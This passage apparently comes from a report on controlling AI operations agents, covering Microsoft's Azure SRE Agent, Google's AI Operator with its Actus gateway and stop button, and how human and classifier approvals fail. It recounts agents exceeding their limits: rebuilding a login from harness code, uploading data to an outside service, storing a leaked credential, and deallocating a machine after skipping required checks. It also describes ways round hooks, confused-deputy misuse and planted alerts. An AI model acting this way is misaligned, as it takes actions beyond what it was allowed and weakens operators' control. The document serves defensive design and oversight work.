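An agent's error rate also depends on which actions are counted. An agent that reads a thousand logs and deletes one disk, the wrong one, has an error rate of about 0.1% per command but 100% per deletion. The second figure is more useful to a team deciding what to let an agent do alone, and reading more logs would improve only the first. The team could count every deletion, restart and configuration change its agent attempts, record how many needed correction, and compare the result with the same count for its engineers. The Kiro agent's session already logs every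 step, so the data for this count already exists, at least for investigations.

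## Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent: limits enforced outside the agent

Amazon's Kiro team lets its agent investigate and leaves the repairs to people, but Microsoft wants its agent to make repairs too. Azure SRE Agent works on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft tells customers the agent can run any Azure command they could run themselves, including commands to restart a website or resize a server.

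Mehta (2026), an engineering manager at Microsoft, describes in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* what the company learned from running the agent in production for a year. Mehta assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because an attacker planted text in a log or with no attacker involved. A written instruction can't guarantee that it won't, and neither can a control that runs where the agent can change it. Microsoft therefore moved its limits into systems that the agent can't read or change.

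### Four failures without an attacker

In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired while it was preparing a proposed code change on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The harness was supposed to supply a new token, but the agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new tokens to a file, including one for obtaining further tokens. The researcher had approved the login, but probably saw only a routine prompt.

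In another test, the agent received an alert with a screenshot attached. It had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the result. The image was only test material, but the agent could have sent a customer's data to an unknown company in the same way.

In the third failure, the agent was investigating a problem when it found a real customer's credential that somebody had left in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and also saved it to memory, with a reminder not to use it. This put the secret in two more places where nobody replacing old credentials would think to look.

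In the last case, the agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines (shutting them down and releasing their hardware). The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine. Microsoft does not report what the machine was for or whether anyone lost service.

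In three of these cases, the agent worked around an obstacle (an expired token, a missing tool, an unavailable check), much as the PocketOS agent did with its credential mismatch. Users want the agent to try another log search when one fails, so training away this persistence entirely would make the agent less useful.

### A separate machine for the agent's commands

At first, the harness, the tools and any code the model wrote ran on one machine, which also held the credentials. Microsoft had copied this setup from coding assistants, which usually have a developer watching. Adding a program to inspect each command before it ran would not have made this setup safe, because code on the same machine can read, modify or shut down that program.

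The model and harness now run separately from the agent's commands, which run in a small virtual machine that belongs to that agent alone. Containers are a lighter way of separating programs, but Microsoft chose virtual machines because containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The agent can inspect files and start programs inside its virtual machine, but the harness's files are no longer there, so it can't read the login procedure it copied in the GitHub case.

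Outbound traffic is denied by default, so the agent can connect only to addresses that someone has allowed. It may still try to upload a screenshot to a text-recognition site, but the request is blocked before any data leaves. Microsoft had already told the agent in its prompt not to send such data out.

A list of allowed addresses can't stop every leak. An operations agent has to reach GitHub, for example, and a thief could easily use GitHub to receive a stolen credential. This is one reason Microsoft decided to keep credentials out of the virtual machine.

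### Credentials that the agent can use but not hold

Programs such as git, which sends code to GitHub, expect to receive a credential and present it. Microsoft left those programs unchanged and gave them a substitute:

1. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is worthless by itself.
2. Git sends its request with the handle to a proxy, a separate program that relays outbound traffic.
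3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If everything matches, the proxy swaps the handle for a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

A handle for sending code to one repository doesn't work for another repository or for changing the first one's settings. Token renewal also happens on the proxy's side, so the agent no longer has a reason or an opportunity to obtain its own token when one expires.

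This protects the credentials that the platform issues, but it does less to stop an agent from using a token that somebody has left in a file, as happened at PocketOS. The outbound rules would block a request with such a token only if they prohibited its destination, and an agent that manages a hosting account must be able to reach the hosting company. Mehta does not explain whether the proxy rejects credentials it did not issue.

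Handles also don't prevent a repeat of the memorised secret, because that credential reached the model as ordinary text. Even a legitimate command can return a password or key in its output. Microsoft is internally piloting a filter that removes sensitive values from a tool's output before the model reads it. Such a filter can remove only what it recognises, so it may miss a password made of common words. It could also hide the cause of a fault. For example, an agent investigating a login failure may need to detect that two passwords differ, though it doesn't need the passwords themselves.

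Microsoft's customer documentation overstates the protection when it says the credential design makes theft "structurally impossible". The same page says in one place that the tool's process receives a short-lived token, and in another that tool code never handles tokens. A platform can also leak information regardless of what the agent chooses to do. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws, concerns this product's gateway. A disclosure flaw doesn't necessarily expose credentials, but it is a reason to doubt that theft is impossible.

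### Correct permission, wrong action

Neither the separate machine nor the handles would have stopped the agent from deallocating the virtual machine. The agent had permission to deallocate machines and did so through a valid route, without stealing or leaking anything.

An administrator grants permission in advance for a whole class of actions, such as deallocating any machine in a certain group. But whether to deallocate a particular machine tonight depends on facts nobody could have known then, such as whether someone is still using it. The five checks were presumably there to establish such facts, and the agent had completed three of them. Instead of completing the other two, it reused the conclusion it remembered from an earlier case, which was not evidence about this one.

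The agent should have left the machine running and told a person which checks had passed, which it could not complete and why. The person may have other ways to find out, such as calling the machine's owner. A Microsoft engineer similarly advises, in a guide on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page, that a read-only agent should report when evidence is missing and identify what the team needs to collect.

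This rule is easy to enforce when the checks are fixed. The tool that deallocates machines can be set to run only if it has five recent results, regardless of what the model writes. A conventional script would also have stopped if its author had treated an error as a failed check. Azure SRE Agent's customers can already build something like this with hooks, which are scripts or model-based judges that examine tool calls and can block them.

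However, logging is likely to fail during large outages, and an agent that stops when it cannot log would then hand its cases to people who are already overloaded. That is acceptable for an idle machine that can wait until morning. The choice is harder when the machine is spreading a fault to others, and a person has to decide which risk to take.

This case also involved an ordinary bug. The agent deallocated the machine through a path that the approval policy did not intercept, so nobody had a chance to refuse.

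### Approval by operation, target and evidence

Most repairs don't come with five fixed checks. For these, Microsoft is building a guard that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores each proposed action before it takes effect. The score depends on three things:

- *The operation.* Restarting a machine usually carries less risk than deallocating it.
- *The target.* The same operation is harmless on a disposable test machine and possibly catastrophic on one that other services depend on.
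- *The evidence.* A host that has provably stopped responding is a better candidate for a restart than one whose check is missing or invented.

Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with insufficient evidence would wait for a person. Mehta compares this to an existing Claude Code feature that classifies actions before they run unattended.

For the checkout restart, this comes much closer to an experienced operator's judgement than a permission does. But the guard needs accurate information about the target, and inaccurate information is a common cause of failures. If a machine is labelled "test" but a customer has come to depend on it, the guard will give it a low score. Google's automation made this kind of mistake with the unused disks.

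The evidence may also be unreliable. Microsoft wants it to be current and corroborated, and the guard is independent of the agent. But if the guard and the agent read the same logs, text that an outsider planted there could mislead them both. Corroboration would have to come from a source the outsider can't write to, such as the machine's own status in Azure.

Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design. He does not say whether the guard uses fixed rules, a model or both, or how high a score must be to stop an action.

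### The confused deputy

One Azure SRE Agent may serve many employees with different permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own identity, which at the "Privileged" level can change systems. Suppose a support worker who is allowed to view the shop's dashboards but not to restart anything asks a Privileged agent to restart the checkout service. Azure accepts the request because the agent's identity is allowed to make it, so the support worker can restart the service through the agent without having permission to restart it herself.

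Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that uses its own authority to act for other people. It is confused when it uses that authority for a request that should have been allowed or refused based on the requester's permissions.

The support worker can also get the agent to act on her advice later, under someone else's authority. She might tell the agent to remember that a slow checkout always needs a restart. When an administrator asks the agent to deal with a slow checkout a week later, it follows the stored advice with the administrator's authority, and nobody in that session knows where the advice came from.

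Microsoft's remedy is to set the caller's permissions before the model starts, using four roles. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it, and users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators can manage its shared memory and connections, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. The caller's role determines which tools the agent has in that session, which systems it can reach, which memory it can see or change and which credentials the proxy may insert. The agent must never expand the caller's authority, though the environment may restrict it.

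Under this rule, the support worker's request would fail because her session would have no restart tool. Her advice would not reach the administrator either, because she could not write to shared memory.

Microsoft's customer documentation leaves unclear how consistently the product applies the rule. According to the page on run modes, only administrators can approve an action. But according to the page on tool access, any user can add a rule to a single conversation that allows a tool to run without approval. Such a rule can't override an administrator's ban, but on a plain reading, it lets users permit in advance an action they aren't allowed to approve when the agent requests it. Some other check may prevent this, though neither page mentions one.

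The rule also works only when there is a caller. When an alert starts a session, there is no caller, and the agent works under its own identity. It then has all the authority an administrator gave that identity, so limiting it again depends on least privilege. An outsider who can trigger an alert, as in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, can start such a session.

Microsoft avoids most of this in a smaller version of the agent for Azure Container Apps, a service for running applications. That version has read-only access and runs under the user's own identity, so it gives users no permissions beyond their own.

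### What Microsoft enforces today

Mehta says that in production the agent can currently read without approval, needs approval to write, and is blocked from deleting. He considers this safe but crude, because it treats every change alike. He says the separate virtual machine and the credential handles are part of the rebuilt system. The filter for secrets is an internal pilot, and Microsoft is still building the risk scoring.

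The customer documentation, which is undated, describes looser settings than his article does:

| | Mehta's article, August 2026 | Customer documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to systems | A person approves each one | Review mode asks first; Autonomous mode does not, and is the default for incident plans and scheduled tasks |
| Deletions | Blocked | An administrator can add a rule that blocks them |
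| Outbound traffic | Denied unless allowed | Customers choose among three modes, one of which is unrestricted |

Mehta may be describing Microsoft's own systems, or the documentation may be out of date. In its Ignite 2026 announcements, Microsoft still lists run modes and approval policies as the controls on what the agent can do, so customers should check their settings rather than rely on the article. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but new incident plans start in Autonomous mode by default. Review mode shows approve and deny buttons only for Azure operations, and the agent sends emails and chat messages without them.

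Microsoft suggests the unrestricted network mode for development, testing and work that isn't sensitive. In that mode, the agent could again upload a screenshot to an outside service.

If an administrator's hook allows a command, that decision overrides every other rule, even a ban on deletions. Microsoft logs each override. A hook can be a model that judges the command, so a mistaken judgement could let a deletion through.

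### One click at a time

Mehta objects to keeping the present boundary indefinitely and having people approve every change, because "the human is still operating the system one click at a time" and the agent is a new interface for the same work. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them. Approving each step leaves the agent no autonomy, but if a person approves only the plan, everything after that runs unchecked. Mehta would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and for other actions that the system can't contain by itself.

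The scale of the agent's use supports this argument. Microsoft (2026) reported in August that the agent had handled more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 of the company's own services. If each incident needed one approval that took a minute, the approvals would take 25,000 hours. The real figure would be lower because many of those incidents probably required no change.

The phrase "one click at a time" also exaggerates how much approval the present boundary involves. Reads need no approval, and most of an operations agent's work is reading. At the Kiro agent's rate of about three writes per hundred calls, an engineer who approves every write still avoids most of the work. The bigger drawback is delay, because at 2:30 a.m. the engineer has to wake up before the agent can change anything. Waiting adds little safety if the action is restarting a test server, but it may add a lot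 if the engineer remembers that a data migration is running.

Microsoft also sells the agent, and an agent that needs less supervision is easier to sell. That is a reason to ask for figures, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Microsoft recommends that customers moving from approvals to autonomy spend two to four weeks in Review mode, then use Autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve. This relies on an inference close to the one the agent made about the virtual machine, that an action is safe because it was safe before. Restarts approved during a month without a big sale or a failed logging service may not be safe when either occurs. A team could reduce the risk by making autonomy depend on the conditions as well as the pattern, which is what the unfinished guard is for.

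### Known gaps and five review questions

Microsoft admits that it is still finding holes. One that it recently closed let the agent take an action blocked in one tool by using another channel that skipped the hooks. Another involved MCP servers, outside programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A server could expand what its tools did after a customer had accepted it, and the protocol could not detect the change.

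Microsoft reports no error rates and no independent test of the new design, so outsiders can't tell how often the four failures occurred before the redesign or whether they have stopped. A useful test would recreate all four situations many times and count attempts separately from successes. The boundary works if the agent still tries to upload screenshots and always fails, but it remains untested if the agent no longer tries, perhaps because the model or its instructions have changed.

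Mehta thinks better models would still need the boundary, because they would make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones could do just as much damage. In October 2026, Microsoft's head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them, as she announced products that limit what agents can do, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*.

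The four failures also changed the questions that Mehta's team asks when it reviews an agent platform. They apply to incidents at other companies as well:

| Review question | A case that shows the problem |
|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the machinery that controls it? | The agent that rebuilt the GitHub login |
| Can it achieve the same effect by another route that avoids the control? | The PocketOS agent, which wrote its own request to Railway |
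| By what paths can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave it? | The uploaded screenshot and the memorised secret |
| Can the platform identify who asked for each action, what it touched, what data it carried, what evidence supported it and whose authority it used? | An agent that works under an engineer's role, as at Amazon |
| Does an action reliably stop being autonomous when evidence is missing, old or ambiguous? | The deallocated virtual machine |

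Mehta writes that a "no" to any of these questions means the agent is unguarded. He can't mean quite that, because "no" is the safe answer to the questions about bypassing the machinery and finding another route.

The question about other routes is probably the hardest to answer with confidence. Microsoft's documentation gives a sample rule that blocks deletion commands in every tool that runs typed commands, but not in Python scripts. An administrator who copies it has to write a separate rule for Python, and a script can express a deletion in many ways. Removing delete permission from the agent's identity is more reliable, because Azure then refuses the deletion whichever tool sent it.

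## Google's AI Operator: autonomy granted by level, with a stop button

Google's operations agent, AI Operator, needs to be able to drain clusters, which means telling the load balancers to stop sending user requests to one group of machines. Draining a cluster can be right at one time and disastrous at another, so Google can't just remove the permission, as it could for an action the agent should never take. Google instead decides how much freedom to give the agent based on the kind of incident, the agent's record with similar incidents and conditions at that moment.

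In the design that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, AI Operator investigates alerts and chooses repairs but can't carry them out. It sends each proposed repair to a separate gateway called Actus, which checks it and then either executes it or asks a person. The paper also calls Actus the Actuation Agent and the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent, but describes the gateway's limits as deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

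### Five levels

Google grades autonomy from L0 to L4 according to who performs each step of an incident response.

| Level | Software does | People do | What an agent needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring | Investigating, approving, acting, handling incidents that take several steps | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Monitoring, investigating | Approving, acting, multi-step incidents | Working tools that engineers have adopted |
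| L2, partial | Monitoring, investigating, acting | Approving, multi-step incidents | Confidence that it proposes correct actions, and a safe way to execute them |
| L3, high | All of these and approving, in well-defined scenarios | Multi-step and novel incidents | High precision and reliability, and strong technical controls |
| L4, full | Everything | Nothing | The ability to manage complex, changing incidents from start to finish |

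The paper's table and prose differ on two points. The table has a column called "Mitigate" where the prose has approval. That column must mean approval, because acting has its own column. The table also shows monitoring as automated at L0, whereas the prose describes L0 as entirely human, with monitoring automated from L1. The table is more realistic here, because even at L0 engineers respond to software-generated alerts.

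Google starts an agent at a low level of autonomy and promotes it as it proves reliable, an approach it calls progressive authorisation. The most important promotion is from L2 to L3, after which nobody approves the agent's changes before they happen. To qualify, an agent needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on past incidents for which experts have verified the right answer. Google doesn't publish the pass mark, and a strict one would be hard to meet. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 cases, that shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. For a kind of incident that occurs once a week, collecting 300 cases takes almost six years. Google would have to pool incidents from many services or accept weaker evidence.

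According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator now works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. They don't define "minor", and other Google sources are more cautious. Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's SRE teams, says in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* that "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point" for changes to production, and that Google allows agents only a fairly limited set of actions. He may have been describing the general rule, or the practice before AI Operator got its L3 permission. Either way, it is unclear how much AI Operator does without approval.

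The levels also don't fit AI Operator perfectly. If its first repair fails, it investigates again and devises another, an ability the paper lists under L4.

### Draining a failing cluster

Suppose the checkout service starts returning errors in one cluster. Put together, the steps in the paper would go roughly like this:

1. *Alert.* Read-only agents spend about two minutes adding context to the alert, such as recent releases and similar past incidents. AI Operator starts several investigations in parallel.
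2. *Hypothesis.* Checkout works in every other cluster, so AI Operator concludes that the fault lies in this cluster and not in the checkout program.
3. *Plan.* Actus offers a list of tools that suit the situation. AI Operator picks the one for draining, and Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
4. *Justification and dry run.* Actus confirms that the action relates to an open incident and that no other action conflicts with it. A dry run predicts where the traffic will go.
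5. *Capacity check.* Actus verifies that the remaining clusters can handle the extra requests.
6. *Risk score.* Actus weighs current conditions. If the risk is low and the agent has L3 permission for this scenario, no person needs to approve.
7. *Execution.* The load balancers stop sending requests to the cluster. A global rate limit restricts how many such changes can happen in a given time.
8. *Follow-up.* Actus checks whether the drain finished. AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.

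AI Operator shows its reasoning throughout, and the on-call engineer can comment on any step or redirect it. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands its notes to that engineer.

Of all the steps, Actus is least able to check the hypothesis. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) warns that models still struggle to tell causation from correlation when they look for the root of a problem. That mistake could spread an outage. For example, one cluster might be failing because it alone receives a kind of request that crashes servers. Draining it would send those requests to the next cluster, which would then fail too. The capacity check would pass, because the number of requests is not the problem.

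The follow-up can also wrongly suggest that the incident is over. An alert that counts errors in the drained cluster will clear whatever the cause was, because a cluster without requests can't return errors. AI Operator needs to check for errors affecting users in every cluster, or it may close the incident when the problem has only moved to another one.

Actus gives some protection against planted text. An outsider who fools AI Operator can't make it install a malicious program through the gateway if the list has no tool for that. But requiring an open incident does little to prevent the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the outsider's own faulty requests set off the alert.

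### The same drain at a regional peak

Suppose the service has five clusters, each able to handle 1,000 requests a second, and traffic is spread evenly. These numbers are invented, but a capacity check has to do the same arithmetic.

| | Quiet night | Regional peak |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests per second | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Load on each of five clusters | 400 | 900 |
| Load on each of four clusters after the drain | 500 | 1,125 |

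On the quiet night, the drain moves users to healthy machines and leaves half the capacity spare. At the peak, the same command pushes all four healthy clusters over their limit. If one of them then crashes, the other three each receive 1,500 requests a second. A problem that affected at most a fifth of users before the drain might soon affect all of them.

The agent has the same permission in both cases, so Google relies on a check at the moment of action, which it calls real-time risk evaluation. The check considers deployments, other incidents, the time of day and the error budget, which is the amount of failure a team has agreed to tolerate over a period. When Actus finds an elevated risk or an abnormal state in production, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Microsoft is still building a similar check.

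The engineer has better options than yes or no. The four healthy clusters have room for another 400 requests a second between them, so she could move that many of the failing cluster's 900. She could also add capacity first. Or, if she knows that the evening peak ends in ten minutes, she could wait.

Her approval takes time. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) mentions a typical target of five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. If every request to the failing cluster fails, a five-minute wait at the peak loses 270,000 requests, which is acceptable to avoid overloading the whole service. The same wait on the quiet night loses 120,000 requests and adds very little safety, because the capacity check has already shown that there is room for the drained traffic. Avoiding that second loss is the best argument for L3, and it applies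 only where a program can check for the main danger.

Waiting also makes the checks go stale, as happened in Amazon's October outage. If the engineer approves after twenty minutes, traffic may have grown, so Actus should repeat the capacity check immediately before the drain. The paper doesn't mention whether it does.

Google also applies condition-based rules to engineers' own AI tools. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a policy layer that can refuse a valid command because of the circumstances, as in the rule "No global restarts during peak traffic". They also note that returning a program to its previous version is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new configuration. Such rules work for dangers that someone has anticipated and a program can detect. For example, if the marketing team forgets to put a sale on the calendar, no risk score will rise until the customers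 arrive.

In Google's walk-through of a simulated outage, an engineer reviews the agent's plan to restart a service, finds it sound and approves it. The restart fails. An error in a recent configuration change had caused the outage, and neither the policy layer nor the engineer had detected it. The mistake only wasted some time, as wrong but harmless repairs usually do. Google's engineers accept some such repairs because they try to reduce the impact on users before they know the cause.

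### A gateway first built for people

Google's engineers were running the right command in the wrong place long before its agents were. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a cluster that has already been drained, but who sends the command to a cluster serving users because of a typing error, a wrong paste or the wrong window.

Google uses a gateway, the Tool Proxy, to keep people from sending commands directly to production. In its case study of safe proxies, an engineer who wants to stop a program sends the command to the gateway, which checks that she belongs to the right group and, if the command is sensitive, waits for a colleague from a second group to approve it. The gateway then runs the command and returns the result, and it logs every request. The target servers reject direct connections except in emergencies.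 The proxy is part of a project that requires every production change to be made by automation, checked by software first, or made through an audited emergency route. Google estimated that the project could have prevented about 13% of the outages it evaluated or made them less severe.

Actus extends this idea to agents, and its capacity check and rate limits apply to both people and agents. That supports the engineers who see the whole matter as access control, since a drain that would overload the service is a bad idea whoever proposes it. But most outages fall outside the 13%, and the Tool Proxy relied on a colleague's judgement for its most sensitive commands, a check that is absent at L3.

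Papapanagiotou and colleagues give two reasons why agents need their own identities, even behind a shared gateway. First, Google reserves some actions for people, and a server can enforce this only if it can tell an agent from a person. Second, investigators need a permanent record that ties each action to a particular agent, which is hard to get when an agent inherits an engineer's role, as at Amazon.

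The gateway also creates risks, which Google's case study lists. If the proxy or something it depends on fails, nobody can use it, so Google runs several copies. Its policies can contain errors. An attacker who controls it can operate from a central point. Engineers also need an emergency route around it, as they did in Amazon's October outage.

Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* states that an engineer needs approval from other Google staff to use even the emergency route into the services on which everything else depends. An L3 agent that could change one of these services unaided would have more freedom than the engineers who built it. Google may exclude these services from "minor incidents", which would be sensible, but the paper gives no list.

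### Past incidents as context and as tests

Google needs to know what the right repair was to grade an agent's repair, and until recently it usually didn't know. In Google's *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, a podcast episode from July 2025, Haria estimated that in 99% of incidents the company didn't know what the on-call engineer had done to fix the problem. Only large incidents got a written postmortem, and the logs and graphs an agent would need to re-examine an incident often disappeared after 20 or 30 days.

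Even good records were hard to compare because teams named repairs inconsistently, sometimes using different words for the same repair or one word for several. Haria's group first used "escalate" for passing a problem to another service's team, but changed it to "delegate" because Google's incident system used "escalate" in another sense and some people took it to mean raising the severity. One agent had trouble because its tools reported times in different time zones. Engineers knew about the difference, but even this trivial piece of operational context had to be written down for the agent.

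A program called IRM-Analyzer now collects chat messages, incident notes and typed commands into a timeline of what responders suspected, which tools they used and what they changed. AI Operator gets examples based on how experts investigated similar incidents. The companion post to the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues describes another system, AI Insights, which extracts lessons from past incidents and labels each incident by risk category. Agents can consult these lessons and labels before they act.

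The timelines also supply test data, which Google grades by how far it trusts the answers. Simple automatic rules produce Bronze answers. Software also produces Silver answers, but Google has measured their accuracy against Gold answers, which human experts have verified. The grades matter because errors in the answers distort the agent's score. Suppose the automatic answers mark 90 of an agent's 100 repairs as correct, but experts find that nine of those 90 were wrong. If the other ten were also wrong, the agent was right 81% of the time, not 90%. Experts can't check every answer, so Google gives them a varied sample that includes rare kinds of incident.

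Every night, Google tests AI Operator on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a fixed comparison scores the final repair. The repair must match the Gold answer exactly, including the program and version, so a vague recommendation to roll back gets no credit. When the agent fails on a real incident, the grading model can write a critique and file a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

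Exact matching is strict, but it measures agreement with past responders, who were not always right. It counts a repair as wrong even when it is better than the engineer's, and accepts a copy of a mediocre one. Google can't settle such cases by trying both repairs because, as Haria notes, nobody wants an unproven agent to drain a live cluster as an experiment.

Gold answers may also contain errors because of how engineers confirm them. When an engineer declares an incident over, the system suggests which repairs she made, and she accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. This saves experts from tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, which would then enter the tests as a verified answer.

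Timelines also record actions more reliably than decisions not to act. If an engineer looks at the traffic graph at the peak and decides not to drain the cluster, she types no command. Unless she explains her decision in the chat, an agent can't learn from the record to leave the cluster alone.

### The stop button

Google's Red Button is a set of emergency controls in Actus. Engineers can use them to pause all running agent actions, block new ones, or revoke L3 everywhere at once, so that every change again needs a person's approval. Revoking L3 is the mildest option, because agents can still investigate and propose repairs. But approval requests then arrive from every service while engineers are busy with a large outage.

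None of the three controls undoes changes already made. After a pause, the drained clusters stay drained, and someone has to work out which ones should get their traffic back. The controls also don't apply to changes an agent makes without going through Actus, as the PocketOS agent did with the request it wrote itself.

How much harm an agent does before it is stopped depends on how fast it can act and how long people take to notice the problem, decide to intervene and press the stop button. If Actus allowed one drain a minute and the engineers needed ten minutes, they would find ten clusters drained. With a limit of one drain every fifteen minutes, they would find one, or two if the next permitted drain fell within those ten minutes. The button is therefore useful only because the rate limit gives engineers time to press it. Google also requires circuit breakers that automatically cut off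 an agent stuck in a loop. The paper doesn't publish its rate limits.

A rate limit cannot prevent the damage from a single destructive command, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Only refusing the command beforehand or building a delay into it can help.

An outage at Google Cloud in June 2025 shows how long a real stop took, though no AI agent was involved. The fault was in Service Control, which checks customers' requests against policies and quotas. According to the incident report, reproduced by Google Cloud customer Ventrata, Google had begun adding new code to Service Control on 29 May, region by region, with a red button to switch it off. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the rollout never tested it. Policy data spread around the world almost instantly, and when such a change arrived, Service Control crashed.

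Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, quotes Google's timeline. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had identified the cause within ten. The button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. The response was quite fast, as Congdon says, but the harmful change had gone everywhere long before a person could have understood it.

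Stopping the cause didn't end the outage everywhere, either. In some larger regions, the restarting programs all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it (Hochstein, 2025, *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*).

The Red Button in Actus should be quicker, because it is a control on a central service and doesn't need a separate rollout. Google describes the pause as instant but gives no measured time. An instant pause would remove the last 30 minutes of the June delay but not the first ten, when engineers were working out what was wrong. An engineer could press the button before she understands the problem, at the risk of pausing a repair that was helping. She needs to know the system well to judge that risk, but Google says in its paper that artificially preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive.

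The paper gives the controls to SREs but doesn't specify whether one SRE can press the stop button alone. Google's two-person rule for sensitive access makes sense for changes, but requiring two people to stop the agent would add minutes at the worst time. A mistaken pause is also usually easier to reverse than a mistaken drain at peak traffic.

### Measured effects

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that two tools reduced the mean time to mitigate, the average time until an incident stops affecting users, even if the underlying defect remains. The first gives the engineer a likely cause and suggests how to verify it. Google compared incidents with and without this tool, and the average was 10% lower with it. The second builds a page of relevant graphs and findings for each incident, and the reported reduction was roughly 44%. A 30-minute average would fall to 27 minutes with the first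 tool or about 17 with the second.

Both figures are for tools that assist engineers, so neither shows that an agent can safely act alone. The first tool is at L1, where an engineer approves and carries out every change. The second mainly saves engineers from searching for data by hand.

The figures are also Google's own and have no margins of error. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", which may be the more familiar ones, and the paper doesn't explain how Google measured it. The same tool's anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but more findings are an improvement only if most are relevant.

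The only result the paper reports for AI Operator itself is that the system has run on thousands of incidents. The paper gives no success rate, no split between L2 and L3, and no count of harmful actions. Google stores every run, so it could probably publish how often engineers reject AI Operator's proposals at L2 and how often they have to reverse its actions at L3.

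## Whether human approval catches bad commands

Google at L2 and Microsoft in production rely on an engineer to read the agent's proposed change and reject it if it is wrong. Most measurements of how well people do this come from coding agents and office assistants, whose users also see a request and click yes or no. In the largest test, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In a much smaller test, people who saw a plain statement of the consequences stopped three out of four forbidden requests.

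### Prompts that users nearly always accept

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% and doesn't explain the difference.

Neither figure proves carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people also reject plans as a matter of taste or to ask for changes. The settings users choose are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts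 switched off.

Approval fatigue is when people stop reading approval requests because there are so many and nearly all are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files and finds that a weakness in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request (some reports had both problems). Those prompts showed commands but not their effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py.

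### A second model as the approver

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides instead of the user. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans outside large companies. It works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
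2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. A refusal goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a command approved, and it removes tool output because outsiders can plant text there. Human approvers, by contrast, often rely on a report that the agent wrote.

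The drawback is that the classifier receives little information about the system. For example, if a log shows that a machine is serving customers, the classifier does not receive that log. Anthropic has since given it some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
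|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases where the agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to operations because those agents were trying to be helpful, as the agent at PocketOS was. But it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

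In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it treated permission to delete three virtual machines as permission to delete three others. A classifier has to infer the meaning of a request that the user already understands.

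### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

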